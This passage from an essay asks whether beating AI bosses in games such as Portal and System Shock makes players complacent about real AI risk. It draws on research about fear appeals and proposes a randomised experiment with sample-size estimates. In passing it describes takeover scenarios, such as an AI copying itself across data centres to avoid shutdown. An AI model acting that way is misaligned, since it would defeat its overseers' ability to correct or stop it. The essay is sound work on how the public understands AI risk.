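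Usually, well under half of the people who start a long story game finish it. The share is probably higher for Portal, which takes only a few hours, and lower for System Shock, which is long and confusing. If between a quarter and a half of Horizon Zero Dawn's first 20 million buyers finished the story, then 5 to 10 million people have defeated HADES. That completion rate is an assumption, and the total leaves out everyone who watched somebody else play on YouTube.

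Some players die several times and give up, so in their version of the story SHODAN still runs the station. If players learn from how a game ends for them, those who quit should have learned that the AI wins, and they may outnumber the people who beat the game.

Low completion rates also weaken any effect on the public. Suppose beating the boss raises confidence by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, but only a third of players beat it and the others' confidence doesn't change. The average effect across all players is then about 0.07 standard deviations. A study would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small.

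### Winning with your own hands

The best argument that games do teach false confidence is that players earn the victory themselves. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people's confidence in their abilities comes mostly from their own successes, and less from watching others succeed. Portal players work out how to aim the rockets themselves, rather than watching other people destroy a robot as they would in *Terminator 2*. Bilandzic and colleagues cite meta-analyses which found that stories persuade people more when people are absorbed in them, and games are very good at absorbing people.

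A player who has beaten fifty bosses has learned fifty times that an enemy who seems invincible has a pattern that patience will reveal. This may be a more damaging lesson than "AI can be beaten", because it applies to any enemy and seems to be true of much of life. A student who fails an exam, for example, can usually take it again. The lesson is dangerous only if people can't recover from their first serious mistake with an advanced AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

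Bandura's theory also gives a reason for doubt, because confidence tends to be specific to a task. Beating GLaDOS should make people more confident about the next room in Portal, and perhaps about other puzzle games. It is much less likely to make them confident about stopping a program that has copied itself to several data centres, just as most people who are good at racing games don't think they could drive a Formula One car.

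Players also know that designers build bosses to lose. A player who can't beat one usually suspects they have missed something, and they are right to, because someone has tested the fight and made sure it can be won. But players may not apply this knowledge to the rest of the story. A player can know that the designers made GLaDOS beatable without asking whether a real AI would also have a body that hangs from the ceiling.

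Games, like films, also spread the idea of hostile AI, whatever happens at the end. Players of *System Shock* spend perhaps twenty hours under threat from SHODAN and a few minutes destroying it. Good stories have made some people more worried about the future. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, write that early exposure to speculative fiction strongly influenced many scholars in the field. Those scholars are a tiny and unusual group, like Young and Carpenter's devoted fans, but their experience counts against the idea that fiction mainly reassures people.

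### When hope makes people act

If beating an AI boss does make people more hopeful, that may be useful. Health researchers have studied for decades how people respond to frightening messages, such as pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems serious, they then judge whether a recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it. People who think they can do something try to reduce the danger, while those who think they can't try to reduce their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

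An experiment at Yale in the 1960s shows why the second judgment matters. Howard Leventhal and two colleagues gave students leaflets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening ones changed the students' attitudes, but only about 3 per cent of students got vaccinated if the leaflet didn't also include a map of the health centre and help them plan when to go. With these instructions, about 28 per cent did.

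Later research supports part of Witte's theory. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do. But the researchers found no conditions under which the messages backfired, so Witte may have been wrong that fear without hope makes people give up.

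On this view, an AI that always wins might be a bad way to warn the public. Theusch is afraid but thinks there is nothing he can do. A game with a beatable machine at least suggests that the future isn't already decided.

AI bosses teach players to do the wrong things. The students at Yale needed directions to the health centre, but Portal shows players how to defeat an AI by throwing its cores into an incinerator, which wouldn't protect anyone from a real one. Waiting until a real AI turns hostile before looking for a weapon would also be a very bad plan. The measures that could help are mostly dull, such as testing systems before release or making companies report incidents, and most of them have to happen before any AI turns hostile.

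A game could teach players to do these things and still let them win, as the Civilization V mod attempts to do. In Intelligence Rising, players can succeed if rival teams reach an agreement and keep it, which is much closer to what governments could do. If the research on warnings applies to AI, designers who want to help should focus more on how the machine loses than on whether it does.

### An experiment that would decide it

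These arguments would not be very hard to test. A researcher could make three versions of one short game. In the first, the player fights a hostile AI and can beat it. In the second, the AI is unbeatable, and the player can only hold out as long as possible. In the third, the player fights a human warlord and can beat him. The levels, weapons and attacks would be identical in all three, and a computer would assign each participant to a version at random.

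Participants would answer the same questions before playing, immediately afterwards and a month later. The last test matters because Appel and Richter found that false beliefs from a story grew stronger over two weeks. Keeping the questions the same also avoids the problem that Hou and colleagues had with their changing statements. The researcher should hide the questions about AI among others about crime, medicine and climate change, so that participants don't guess the purpose and give the answer they think the researcher wants.

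The most important questions would be these:

- If an advanced AI tried to take control, how likely is it that people could stop it?
- Could its makers switch it off, and would it be running in one place or many?
- Should governments require safety tests before companies release such systems?
- Would the participant sign a petition or write to a politician about it, with a real chance to do so at the end?

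The last two are necessary because two of the views make the same prediction about confidence. Compared with people who fought the unbeatable AI, those who beat theirs should answer as follows:

| View | Confidence that people could stop a real AI | Support for precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Winning makes people complacent | Higher | Lower |
| Players know that bosses are built to lose | No different | No different |
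| Hope makes people act | Higher | Higher |

A study could reasonably aim to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but could matter across millions of players. Each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. For a difference of 0.2, that is about 392 people per group, or 1,176 across three groups. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,570 per group, and detecting one of 0.5 would take about 63.

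If a quarter of participants don't come back after a month, the researcher needs to start with about 523 per group. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a session that they expected to last an hour. At that rate, 1,569 participants in three groups would cost about $26,000, plus the follow-up and the cost of making the game. That is far less than a studio spends on most games, which may be the main reason the lack of a study is surprising.

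The comparison has one serious flaw, which is that losing to an unbeatable enemy may annoy people, who may then give gloomier answers about everything. A fourth version with an unbeatable warlord would show how much of the difference comes from frustration. But the researcher would then be comparing two differences, which requires twice as many people per group, or 3,136 in total.

Everyone in the beatable versions also has to win. If a third of them gave up, the researcher couldn't just drop them, because the remaining players would be the more patient and skilful ones. The game would need generous retries and a fight that nearly anyone could finish within the hour, which designers know how to make.

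An hour in a laboratory can't reproduce twenty years of beating bosses, so a lab study that found no effect wouldn't refute the argument from repetition. A studio could run a longer test by randomly giving players of a real game different endings and surveying them a month later. The studio would have to act quickly, because players would compare endings online within a day.
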